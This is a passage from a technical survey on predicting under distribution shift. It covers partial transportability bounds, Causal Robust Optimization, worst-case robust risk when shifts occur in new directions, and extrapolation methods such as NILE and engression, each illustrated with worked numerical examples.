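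Sample size also affects how often the method detects a problem. One test used data from a marketing experiment, altered so that the outcome mechanism differed for some customers, which made every set of characteristics invalid. When the change affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of characteristics in all 20 runs, even with only 50 experimental cases. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 cases and in 10 of 20 with 1,000. The comparison also requires recorded results from people in the target who already receive the treatment, so it can't help with a treatment or a model that is new there.

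Jin and colleagues suggest a way to make predictions for a target setting before measuring any outcomes there. In their data, the unexplained change in outcomes between settings was often no larger than the change in recorded characteristics, when both were measured on a suitable standardised scale. Researchers can therefore use the change in characteristics to decide how much wider to make their prediction intervals. Intervals built this way contained the actual results about as often as intended, and were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst case. Jin and colleagues expect the pattern to hold when two sites differ in many small, accidental ways. They warn against relying on it when recruitment changes, for example when one study uses university students and the next only middle-aged people.

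## What can be promised when the assumptions do not settle the answer?

Even when a predictor's error rate is not transportable, someone deciding whether to use the predictor can still look for an upper bound on the error rate that holds in every causal model consistent with the data and assumptions. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this *partial transportability*. They look for the *tight* upper bound, which the error rate reaches in at least one of those models, so any lower figure could be exceeded.

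### Response types

Suppose again that two fair coins, $X$ and $Y$, agree in 90% of trials. $X$ may influence $Y$, and the two may share a hidden cause. The target environment sets $X$ by tossing a fresh coin. How often will the guess $Y = X$ be wrong there?

Infinitely many SCMs fit this description, because the hidden cause can take any number of values. But each of them amounts to sorting the trials into four *response types*: $Y$ is 0 whatever $X$ is, $Y$ is 1 whatever $X$ is, $Y$ equals $X$, or $Y$ is the opposite of $X$. A model described only by the proportions of these types and how they vary with $X$ is a *canonical model*. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced the idea in the 1990s to study drug trials in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment.

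The data limit the proportions of the types but don't determine them. For example, a trial in which both coins show 1 may be of the type "always 1" or the type "copy". The error rate is highest if $Y$ is constant in all the trials where the coins agreed and does the opposite of $X$ in all the trials where they disagreed. After a fresh toss, the guess is then wrong in half of the first group, which contributes 45 percentage points, and in all of the second, which contributes another 10, for a maximum of 55%. The error rate is lowest, at 5%, if $Y$ copies $X$ in all the trials where the coins agreed and is constant in all the trials where they disagreed.

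| Assumptions about the coins | Error rate of the guess $Y = X$ in the target |
|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$, with no hidden cause | 10% |
| A hidden cause is possible, and the target sets $X$ by a fresh toss | 5% to 55% |
| A hidden cause is possible, and the target may set $X$ in any way, even in response to that cause | 0% to 100% |

The last row is a correct answer but a useless one.

Jalaldoust and colleagues extend the method to several environments. Each environment $i$ gets its own canonical model $N^i$, the target gets $N^*$, and the upper bound is the solution of

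$$\max_{N^1,\dots,N^K,\,N^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{N^*}[\ell(Y, h(X))]$$

under two sets of constraints. Each source model must reproduce the data from its environment. And if the selection diagram has no node on a variable for some pair of environments, the response types of that variable must be equally common in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that for variables with finitely many values the result is the tight bound, so nothing is lost by considering only canonical models.

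### Three classifiers

A bound of this kind can favour a predictor that neither ordinary training nor following the advice to use only causes would select. Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate this with a label $Y$ that has ten binary causes. $Y$ is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden factor flips it in 20% of cases. A second variable, $W$, records the hidden factor, with an error rate of about 1% or 2% in the two source environments and 50% in the target. A third variable, $Z$, is an effect of both $Y$ and $W$, copying $Y$ in 90% of cases and $W$ in the other 10%. The causes and $W$ may change between environments, but the mechanisms that produce $Y$ and $Z$ stay the same.

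| Classifier | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses the ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Predicts that $Y$ equals $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier uses $W$ to undo the flips, which works only while $W$ is accurate. The second, the causal predictor, misses every flip, so its error is 20% everywhere.

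The third uses only an effect of $Y$, yet it is accurate in all three environments. It can be wrong only when $Z$ copies $W$, which happens in 10% of cases, so its error cannot exceed 10% even if $W$ always disagrees with $Y$. Changes in the causes or in $W$ don't affect this limit, because they don't change how often $Z$ copies $W$. The blood test in the earlier medical example was also an effect, but its mechanism could change. If $Z$'s mechanism could change too, $Z$ could be wrong every time.

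A wide bound can still be useful if all of it falls on one side of the decision threshold. A hospital that can accept an error rate of 15% could use the third classifier without knowing whether its error will be 4% or 10%.

### Searching with neural networks

The number of response types grows very fast with the number of causes. A binary variable with $k$ binary causes has $2^{2^k}$ of them, which is 4 for one cause and a 309-digit number for ten. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore use *neural causal models*, in which a neural network represents each mechanism. Each network takes a variable's direct causes and some random noise as input, and variables with a common hidden cause share noise.

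Each environment has its own set of networks, but two environments share a network for any mechanism that the diagram marks as the same in both. Training fits the source networks to the source data and adjusts the free parts of the target networks to make the predictor's error as large as possible. To reduce computation, the algorithm first estimates every part of the target distribution that carries over from a source, then searches only over the rest.

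With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the maximum is again the tight bound. But a gradient search may stop below the maximum, and its result is then not a guarantee because it underestimates the worst case. This seems to have happened in the published tests. For the first classifier, the search found a worst-case error of about 90%, but the error is 100% if $W$ always records the opposite of the hidden factor. For the third, Jalaldoust and colleagues report 5%, but their equations allow 10%.

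The gap is larger in Jalaldoust and colleagues' test with one binary input $X$, a label $Y$ and a hidden common cause. The target shares the mechanism of $Y$ with the first source and the mechanism of $X$ with the second. The classifier predicts the opposite of $X$ and is wrong in about 11% of cases in the first source and 6% in the second. They report a worst case of 18%. But under the example's equations, $Y$ is 0 in 77% of cases in the first source, and the data fit a model in which $Y$ would have been 0 in all those cases whatever $X$ was. In the second source, $X$ is 0 in 86% of cases. The hidden cause can link the two in any way, so both can be 0 in 77% of cases in the target, and the classifier is wrong in all of them.

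For problems this small, the optimisation can be a linear programme, and standard software finds its exact maximum. For large problems, it is safer to treat the figure from the neural method as a lower limit on how badly a predictor can perform. A high figure is then a good reason to reject the predictor, but a low one is weaker evidence in its favour.

### Training against the worst case

The same search can help to train a predictor. *Causal Robust Optimization* (CRO) first finds the target environment, among those that fit the data and the diagram, where the current predictor does worst, and draws a sample from it. It then retrains the predictor to minimise its largest error over all the samples collected so far. CRO repeats these steps until the search no longer finds an environment where the predictor does much worse than in those already collected. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that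 for discrete variables the process stops, and that with enough data the predictor's worst-case risk comes close to the best possible, provided that each search succeeds.

In the example with ten causes, CRO found the third classifier, $Y = Z$, without any hint that an effect would be the best choice. The search for worst cases also led to an effect in a simulation of Alzheimer's disease where only the mechanism that determines blood pressure could change. A predictor based on a symptom of the disease still performed well, while two predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance.

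On Colored MNIST, where only the mechanism of the colour could change, the search found these worst-case error rates:

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 95% |
| Group DRO (minimises the largest error over the source environments) | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Greyscale images | 25% |
| CRO | about 25% |

CRO started from a random classifier with an error of 50%. The first adversarial sample happened to link green with the label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour, and its worst-case error rose to nearly 100%. The second sample linked red with the label 1. To do well on both samples, a classifier had to use the digit, and its error fell to 25%, the share of labels the designers had flipped at random.

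Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only CRO received the diagram. Anyone who knows that only the colour can change could also convert the images to greyscale and get the same result. CRO is more useful when the diagram is known but its consequences for prediction are hard to see, as with the ten causes.

### Shifts in new directions

A selection diagram shows which mechanisms may change, but not by how much. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, make the size of the change part of the problem. In their linear model, the inputs and the outcome in environment $e$ are

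$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^\top X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ is the only part whose distribution varies. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated because of hidden confounding. The user supplies a matrix $M$ that limits the mean square of the target's shift in every direction. The *robust risk* of a predictor with coefficients $b$ is its largest mean squared error over all shifts within that limit:

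$$R_{\text{rob}}(b) = (\beta - b)^\top(\Sigma_\eta + M)(\beta - b) + 2(\beta - b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \sigma_\xi^2.$$

Here $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance of $\eta$, $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ is its covariance with $\xi$, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the variance of $\xi$. A shift does harm in proportion to the squared difference between $b$ and the true coefficients in the direction of the shift.

Source data determine $\beta$ only in directions in which the source environments differ. This is enough for anchor regression, which protects against larger versions of the source shifts. If the target can also shift in a new direction, the robust risk is only partially identified, and Kostin and colleagues take its largest value over all the coefficients that fit the source data. Without a further assumption that value is infinite, so the user must also supply an upper bound $C$ on the length of $\beta$.

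For example, suppose a model predicts blood pressure $Y$ from salt intake $X_1$ and body weight $X_2$, all in standardised units. Salt intake differs between the source hospitals, and we can use this variation to find that its true coefficient is 1. Average weight is the same in all the hospitals. Within each hospital, regression on both inputs also gives weight a coefficient of 1, with a mean squared error of 1. But the true coefficient $a$ of weight could be 1 if the association is causal, 0 if it comes entirely from a hidden common cause, or negative if confounding hides a protective effect.

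If weight shifts by $c$ in the target, the predictor $X_1 + bX_2$ has an error of

$$1 + (1-b)^2 + (a-b)^2c^2.$$

The first two terms are its error in the source. If the user assumes that $a$ lies between −1 and 1 and that $|c| \le s$, then for $b \ge 0$ the worst case is $a = -1$ and $c = s$, which gives $1 + (1-b)^2 + s^2(1+b)^2$.

| Largest shift $s$ | Worst case for regression ($b = 1$) | Worst case without weight ($b = 0$) | Best $b$ | Worst case for the best $b$ |
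|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Once the possible shift reaches 1, the best predictor does not use weight. Similarly, in the general theorem, the best predictor does not use the new directions once the shift in them is large enough. Anchor regression gives $b = 1$ here for every value of its parameter $\gamma$, because the source hospitals do not differ in weight. It therefore has the same worst case as ordinary regression.

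Ignoring weight does not make the guarantee constant, because blood pressure itself may respond to weight. For the general model, Kostin and colleagues prove that the worst-case robust risk is

$$R_0(b) + \gamma\,(\beta_S - b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta_S - b) + \gamma'\left(C_{\text{ker}} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert\right)^2.$$

$R_0(b)$ is the error in an unshifted source environment, and $\beta_S$ is the part of $\beta$ that the source data determine. The second term covers shifts of strength $\gamma$ in directions seen in training. The third covers shifts of strength $\gamma'$ in the new directions, which form the columns of $R$. $C_{\text{ker}}$ is the largest size that $C$ allows for the unknown part of $\beta$. Since no choice of $b$ can reduce $C_{\text{ker}}$, the lowest error that can be guaranteed eventually grows in proportion to $\gamma'$.

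### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues tested the resulting predictor on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They chose 28 genes that were always active and predicted each from the three others most strongly related to it. Each training set had 10,691 ordinary cells and only 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. One training set for each choice of suppressed gene made 84 in all. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had one of the other two predictor genes suppressed, and the rest had the same gene suppressed as in training.

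When the test cells had only the familiar suppression, anchor regression and a related method called DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third of the cells had a new suppression, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the worst-case predictor did best. Its lead grew with the share of new suppressions. As the shifts became stronger, its error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

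In the experiment, Kostin and colleagues compared predictors but did not check whether the predictors' errors stayed below a promised limit. They set the shift strength to 50 and $C_{\text{ker}}$ to 1 for all 28 genes. These round numbers worked, which suggests that choosing a useful predictor does not require precise inputs.

### Who supplies the size of the shift?

The blood pressure example also shows why choosing a predictor is easier than guaranteeing a bound on its error. Ignoring weight is the best choice for every $s$ of at least 1, so a user who is sure only that large shifts are possible can still choose a predictor. But the guaranteed bound on its error is 3 if $s = 1$ and 6 if $s = 2$. If the user allows $a$ to lie between −3 and 3, the bound for $s = 2$ rises to 38. If weight has no effect, the predictor's true error is 2 whatever the shift.

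The user can calculate the limit $M$ directly from a sample of inputs from the target, even without outcomes. Without such a sample, one option is to use a multiple of the source shifts, as anchor regression does, but this does not cover shifts in new directions. Someone who knows the target has to judge those, such as a doctor who knows how much heavier the patients at another hospital could plausibly be. The limit on the coefficients is harder to set because it concerns an effect that the source data cannot isolate. Kostin and colleagues leave the practitioner to choose it in advance.

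Whoever supplies these numbers takes responsibility for the guarantee, and a developer who wants to sell a predictor has a reason to keep them small. A buyer can protect itself by setting the range of shifts before seeing any results, or by asking how large a shift would have to be before the error could exceed the promised limit. In the example, if a buyer needs an error of at most 4 and accepts that $a$ lies between −1 and 1, the guarantee holds for shifts in weight up to about 1.41.

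Bounds can also help researchers choose which data to collect next. Data from one more source hospital with a different average weight would determine $a$. If $a$ were 0, the best predictor for shifts up to 2 would have a guarantee of 1.8. Even at $a = -1$, the least favourable value, the guarantee would be 4.2, compared with 6 before.

### What a few labelled target cases add

Labelled cases from the target environment can replace a causal bound. As with an ordinary test set, about 100 random cases are enough to estimate the model's error rate there to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, without a causal diagram. A causal bound of 5% to 55% then adds little, though the estimate applies only to the environment the cases came from.

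A small sample is often not enough to train a good predictor, but causal structure can help here too. *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, gives an example in which all variables are digits from 0 to 9. In the source, $Y$ is $X_1 - X_2$ plus a little noise, keeping only the last digit. In the target, it is $X_3 - X_2$ with the same noise. The relation between $Y$ and the three inputs has changed, so an ordinary selection diagram would place a node on $Y$ and rule out any transfer. But both environments use the same subtraction, so someone who knows which digits are subtracted in each can learn subtraction from the source, apply it to the right digits in the target, and be correct 91% of the time without any target data.

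Without that knowledge, a learner can try every way to match source inputs to target inputs or to use target data alone. There are at most 98, and the learner trains a predictor for each and keeps the one that does best on held-out target cases. Learning from the target alone would mean estimating the outcome for each of 1,000 combinations of digits. With $M$ inputs, $K$ sources and $n$ target cases, the search adds a term of order $\sqrt{KM\log M/n}$ to the loss achievable with full knowledge.

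Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this to sequences, in which each item depends on earlier ones. The number of target cases required grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, whereas learning from the target alone can require exponentially many. Trying every structure would take far too long, so they first train one model on source data to learn a set of reusable mechanisms. They then fine-tune it on target data to choose a mechanism and its inputs for each position, or to fall back on a model trained only on the target. The polynomial rate holds only if every relevant target mechanism occurs somewhere in the sources and there is no hidden confounding. They designed their simulations to meet both conditions.

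*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many cases from the target population are needed to benefit from incomplete causal knowledge. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a target population whose skin tone differs from that of the source population. One symptom is known to depend on skin tone, but it is unknown whether the other does. That leaves two candidate sets of inputs, the causes alone or the causes with the second symptom. Researchers can use source data to train a predictor on each set, but they cannot tell from those data which predictor is better in the target population.

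In linear regression, the answer depends on the gap between the candidates' target errors. With plenty of source data, inputs that do not shift too far, and $m$ candidates, $n$ labelled target cases are enough to benefit from the better predictor if the gap is larger than about $\log m/n$. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably gain this benefit, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. The threshold grows only logarithmically with $m$, so adding many candidates raises it only slightly.

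In the earlier medical example, if the target's machine adds 3 to every blood test, the causal predictor has an error of 1 and the all-features predictor has an error of 2.75. If the machine adds 1.5, the errors are 1 and 1.06. The second gap is 28 times smaller, so finding the better predictor takes about 28 times as many labelled cases, but choosing the wrong one would raise the error by only 0.06. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large, which is also when a few labelled cases are enough to identify the better predictor.

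The required gap can also depend on how the candidate is selected. Picking the one with the lowest error on the target sample may require a gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is much larger than $1/n$. Kostin and colleagues instead start by comparing each candidate with a model trained only on the target sample, and drop any that differ too much from it. If none is left, the method returns the target-only model, so a set of wrong causal assumptions does little harm. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates, discards those whose predictions are too far from the combination, and repeats.

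## What if the new conditions lie outside anything in the training data?

The linear model of blood pressure gives a prediction for any salt intake because its slope is the same at every intake, but most real relationships stop being linear at some point. If the training data come from patients with ordinary diets, the data may contain little evidence about someone who eats five times as much salt as any of those patients.

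Suppose a model predicts how patients respond to a drug, and its training data contain doses from 0 to 1. The target environment can be new in three ways. Doctors may give a dose of 3, which lies outside the training support. They may keep doses between 0 and 1 but choose them in a new way, for example based on symptoms that nobody recorded. Or they may combine the drug with another that did not exist when the data were collected, which adds a variable and an arrow to the causal graph. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for flexible predictors assume test data with the same distribution as the training data, so these guarantees cover none of the three cases.

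### A correct graph does not give the shape of the function

Suppose a large randomised trial has shown that the average response equals the dose for doses between 0 and 1. We also know the causal graph, in which dose causes response and the two share no hidden cause. The average response to a dose of 3 is still unknown. It is 3 if the response keeps rising at the same rate, 1 if it levels off at a dose of 1, and −1 if the drug becomes harmful beyond that dose and the response falls as fast as it rose. All three functions fit both the graph and the trial results.

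The graph does imply that the average response to a dose of 0.5 is the same whether a doctor or a coin toss chose it. This justifies extending the trial's results to new ways of choosing a dose, but not to doses the trial didn't test.

Without a further assumption, the prediction at 3 depends on the learning method. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares several. Linear regression continues the line and predicts 3. Methods based on decision trees reuse the nearest training cases and predict about 1. Neural networks can fit the training data almost perfectly and still predict anything outside them. On air pollution data, networks trained on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's values made widely scattered predictions above that range, even when they differed only in their random starting weights.

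### When are the training data enough?

Christiansen and colleagues worked out conditions under which training data are enough to choose a good predictor for new interventions. In their model,

$$X = g(A) + \xi_X, \qquad Y = f(X) + \xi_Y.$$

$A$ is an outside influence on $X$, independent of the noise, and a hidden variable $H$ may affect both noise terms. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of interventions on $X$ or $A$ that might occur in the target, and let $R_i^M(h)$ be the risk of predictor $h$ under intervention $i$ if $M$ is the true model. The training distribution *admits distribution generalisation* to $\mathcal{I}$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is one predictor $f^*$ such that

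$$\sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i^M(f^*) \;\le\; \inf_h \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i^M(h) + \varepsilon$$

for every model $M$ that reproduces the training distribution. The same predictor has to be nearly the best in all of these models, but the definition does not require its risk to be low.

The next table gives conditions that are sufficient.

| Interventions act on | New values of $X$? | What the training data must determine |
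|---|---|---|
| $X$ | No | $f$ on the support of $X$ |
| $X$ | Yes | $f$ everywhere |
| $A$ | No | $f$ on the support of $X$, and $g$ at every value $A$ may take |
| $A$ | Yes | $f$ everywhere, and $g$ at every value $A$ may take |

The set $\mathcal{I}$ of interventions on $X$ must also either contain at least one that removes confounding or consist only of interventions that preserve it. An intervention *removes* confounding if it makes $X$ independent of the hidden variable $H$, as randomising the dose does. It *preserves* confounding if $H$ still affects $X$ only through $\xi_X$, as when every doctor adds 0.2 to the dose they would otherwise have given.

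Whether the data determine $f$ everywhere depends on which functions we allow. If $f$ is a straight line or a polynomial of known degree, its values on the support determine it everywhere. But Christiansen and colleagues proved that if $f$ can be any continuous function and interventions produce values outside the support, every predictor's worst-case risk can exceed the best possible by any amount.

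A limit on the slope gives a weaker guarantee. If the slope of $f$ stays between $-K$ and $K$, and every target input is within $\delta$ of the support, then a predictor from the same class that equals $f$ on the support has an excess risk of at most $4\delta^2K^2$ under interventions that remove confounding. In the drug example with $K = 1$, the bound for a dose of 3 is 16, the squared difference between the highest and lowest possible values, 3 and −1. For a dose of 1.1, the bound is 0.04.

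Knowing the shape of $f$ may not be enough when $A$ takes new values. Suppose $A$ is the drug's price, and a price cut larger than any before raises doses by an unknown amount. With hidden confounding, the best predictor depends on that amount even if $f$ is linear. Christiansen and colleagues proved that in this setting, if $g$ can be any continuous function, every predictor except $f$ can do arbitrarily badly.

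### When an intervention changes how a hidden cause acts

Generalisation can also fail when the training data determine $f$ completely and $X$ takes no new values. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with a family of linear models. Let $A$, $\varepsilon_X$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_H$ be independent with variance 1, let $H = \sigma\varepsilon_H$, and let

$$X = \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H, \qquad Y = \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}H.$$

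Since $H/\sigma$ is $\varepsilon_H$, the training distribution is the same for every $\sigma$. The training data therefore can't distinguish a hidden cause that varies a lot but has a weak effect from one that varies little but has a strong effect. If $\gamma$ is not zero, $A$ can serve as an instrument, so the data still determine $\beta$.

Now suppose that somebody in the target environment can observe $H$ and sets $X = H$. Then $\varepsilon_H = X/\sigma$, and

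$$Y = \left(\beta + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The best coefficient now depends on $\sigma$, which no amount of training data can reveal. A predictor $bX$ has an error of $1 + (1 - (b - \beta)\sigma)^2$. For $\beta = 1$ this gives:

| $\sigma$ | Best coefficient | Its error | Error of $b = 1$ | Error of $b = 1.1$ | Error of $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
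| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 82 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 2 | 82 | 9,802 |

Every coefficient other than $\beta$ has an arbitrarily large error if $\sigma$ is large enough, and $\beta$ always has twice the lowest possible error. So no single predictor is close to the best in all the models.

The causal predictor is suboptimal here, but it can still be safe to use. Interventions on $X$ do not change $\xi_Y$, so the predictor has an error of 2 under all of them, and the training data are enough to calculate this error. A user who can accept an error of 2 still has a guarantee, although someone who knew $\sigma$ could halve the error.

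### Continuing in a straight line

To predict at new values of $X$, a method needs an assumption about $f$ there. Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, assumes that $f$ continues in a straight line. It fits a smooth curve within the training range and extends each end at its slope there.

NILE uses $A$ as an instrument to handle confounding. If the fitted curve equals $f$, its residuals are unrelated to $A$. The method therefore minimises the squared error plus a penalty for roughness and a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for the part of the residuals that $A$ can predict. It chooses the smallest $\lambda$ at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between the residuals and $A$. Without confounding, $\lambda$ stays close to zero and NILE is almost the same as ordinary regression extended in straight lines beyond the data.

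The evidence comes from simulations with 200 observations each, in which $f$ really was linear outside the central 90% of the data. Ordinary regression was biased under confounding. An existing instrumental-variables method that assumes nothing about the shape of $f$ did slightly better than NILE inside the support but worse outside it.

Christiansen and colleagues also tested functions that curve outside the training range. NILE's errors grew with the curvature, but extrapolating in a straight line still worked better than not doing so. At the largest curvature they tested, $f$ differs from the line by 2 at a distance of 1 beyond the training range. This difference alone gives a squared error of 4, about 90 times the noise in $Y$.

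### Noise that reaches past the edge of the data

Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, assumes that noise acts on the input, so that $Y = g(X + \eta)$, whereas most regression models add it to the outcome, so that $Y = g(X) + \eta$. Engression's assumption would be reasonable if patients absorb somewhat more or less of a drug than the recorded dose. Some patients with a recorded dose of 1 would then respond as if they had been given a higher dose.

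Suppose that training doses run from 0.5 to 1, that absorption varies by up to 0.4 in either direction with a median of zero, and that $g(x) = x^2$. Someone who does not know $g$ can still find its value at 1.4:

1. The median response at each dose gives $g$ between 0.5 and 1.
2. The highest response at dose 0.5 is 0.81. This is also the median response at dose 0.9, so the largest noise must be 0.4.
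3. The highest response at dose 1 is 1.96, so $g(1.4) = 1.96$, although nobody received a dose of 1.4.

Engression applies this reasoning to the whole distribution at once. It trains a neural network to generate random outcomes for each input by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|Y - \hat Y| - \tfrac12|\hat Y - \hat Y'|\,\right],$$

where $\hat Y$ and $\hat Y'$ are two independent outputs for the same input. The first term keeps the outputs close to the data, and the second keeps them from all being the same. A network that fits only the mean or the median would discard the information in the extremes.

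Shen and Meinshausen proved that if $g$ is nonlinear and always rises or always falls, and the noise is symmetric and independent of $X$, engression recovers $g$ up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ beyond the training range, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest noise. Larger noise therefore allows extrapolation farther from the training data. But if the slope of $g$ cannot exceed $L$, the functions that fit the training medians differ by up to $2L$ at a dose of 3, and engression reduces this only to $1.6L$.

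If the noise enters after the nonlinearity, the highest response at dose 1 is $g(1) + 0.4$, which carries no information about $g(1.4)$. Shen and Meinshausen proved that with this kind of noise, a quadratic function and two training doses, engression approaches the straight line through the two points. With $f(x) = x + x^2$ and doses of 0.5 and 1, that line gives 7 at a dose of 3, but the true value is 12.

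They also tested engression on 59 prediction tasks from climate science, biology, public health and other fields. They trained each method on one end of the predictor's range and tested it on the other, using 590 splits in all. The next table shows how often each method's squared error exceeded the best method's on the same split by more than a given amount.

| Method | Over 10% worse | Over 30% worse | Over 100% worse |
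|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute error | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Neural network, squared error | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Nearly every pair of variables appeared in both directions, and engression's assumption cannot hold exactly in both unless the relation is linear, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of the assumption. But the table only ranks methods, so it does not show whether the best one was accurate enough to use. Linear regression often came second, perhaps because many of these relations were nearly straight outside the training range.

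Later work applies the idea to other problems. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) uses the same noise assumption to estimate causal effects, and proves that its method can recover the median outcome at treatment levels outside the observed range. *ANGLE* (2026) adapts engression to outcomes that are angles. Its theory assumes analytic functions, but continuing such a function beyond the training range requires knowing its exact values within that range. For example, adding $0.001x^{10}$ to a function changes it by at most 0.001 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, which few datasets could reveal. At $x = 3$, the same term changes the function by about 59.

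Inputs can also be familiar one at a time but new in combination. Suppose two drugs have been tested separately but never together. The functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ agree whenever one dose is zero, but if both doses are 1 they give 2 and 3. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use noise inside the interaction term to tell such functions apart. If the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise, and some structural conditions hold, data on single drugs determine the response to every combination within the tested ranges. Šola and colleagues report good predictions for real drug combinations, although their neural network does not enforce all the theory's assumptions.

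### New actions that lead to familiar states

An action outside the training range may still produce intermediate states that the training data contain. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study the model

$$Z = MA + V, \qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U.$$

Here $A$ could be the prescribed dose, $Z$ the level of the drug in the blood, and $V$ the natural variation between patients. A hidden cause may link $V$ and $U$. They prove that a regression of $Y$ on $A$ cannot predict the effect of a dose outside the training range. Measurements of $Z$ make this possible, because

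$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A = a)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Ma + V)].$$

Regressing $Z$ on $A$ gives $M$, and subtracting $MA$ from $Z$ gives each patient's $V$. A second regression fits $Y$ as the sum of a function $\ell(Z)$ and a function of $V$, and the function of $V$ accounts for the confounding. The prediction for the new dose $a$ is the average of $\ell(Ma + V)$ over the patients.

The theorem assumes that $V$ can take any value, so every blood level has some chance of appearing in the training data. But a finite sample may contain few or no levels far from the usual range. If $M = 1$ and $V$ has a standard normal distribution, 2.3% of patients on a dose of 1 have a level above 3, but only about one in 3.5 million has a level above 6.

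Often nobody can measure $Z$ directly, and the data contain only something that depends on it, such as an image. For this case, Saengkyongam and colleagues train an encoder, a network that turns the image into a few numbers. These numbers must depend linearly on $A$ on average, and they must contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Under further technical conditions, the encoder recovers $Z$ up to a linear transformation and a shift, which is enough for the prediction.

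The method was tested only in simulations. An ordinary neural network failed outside the training range. The new method was nearly perfect when the training actions ranged from −1.2 to 1.2 and less accurate when they covered a narrower range. With actions of up to ten dimensions, its errors were close to those of a version that was given the true $Z$.

### New variables and new arrows

A variable that seems new may be one that never varied before, as with expected inflation in Lucas's example and the mother's control of food in Tamil Nadu. Likewise, everyone's dose of the second drug is zero until that drug exists. The response is a function $f(x, z)$ of the first drug's dose $x$ and the second's dose $z$, and the data cover only $z = 0$. Once somebody has named the variable, the problem is to predict the response at input values missing from the data. The trial result $f(x, 0) = x$ is consistent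 with a second drug that adds 1 to every response and with one that blocks the first drug completely.

A new arrow between two inputs does not affect the causal predictor, but a new arrow into $Y$ changes the equation for $Y$. Christiansen and colleagues' framework excludes changes to that equation.

The framework also covers some graphs that look different from its own, if one can rewrite both the training and target distributions as interventions in its model. In the earlier medical example, exposure affects severity and severity affects a blood test. One can rewrite this example by treating the noise in severity as a hidden cause of both severity and the test result. A shift in the blood test then preserves confounding, so the theorems apply. But in the rewritten model, setting exposure by hand neither removes nor preserves confounding, so the theorems give no guarantee for it. Because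 their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a shift that fails them can still be harmless, as the change in exposure was for both predictors in the earlier calculation.

### How would anyone notice a wrong assumption?

Unseen values are the easiest kind of novelty to detect, because a system can check for one, such as a dose of 3, before anyone knows the outcome. It can then refuse to predict or ask for human review. This is less practical with many inputs. Šola and colleagues cite work showing that in high dimensions most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training points. A system that flagged every such point would produce so many warnings that they would be of little use.

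Error bars may not give a warning either. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of its intervals from errors on earlier cases, and the intervals are valid if new cases come from the same distribution. Shen and Meinshausen note that reweighting the earlier cases does not correct for a change in distribution outside the training support, where the weights become infinite.

Researchers can check some assumptions against the training data. If noise enters before the nonlinearity, responses must be more spread out where the curve is steeper. In the example with $g(x) = x^2$, they range from 0.01 to 0.81 at dose 0.5 and from 0.36 to 1.96 at dose 1. An equal spread at both doses would be evidence against the assumption. Researchers cannot check NILE's straight-line assumption this way, because it concerns only values outside the data. They can hide the top of the training range and test whether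 a method predicts it, but success between 0.7 and 1 is little evidence that the method will work at a dose of 3.

A new kind of intervention can be impossible to detect from inputs alone. In the example where somebody sets $X = H$, suppose they instead drew $X$ at random from the same distribution. The inputs would look identical, but the best coefficient would be $\beta$ for the random draw and $\beta + 1/\sigma$ for $X = H$. Distinguishing the two cases requires outcomes from the target.

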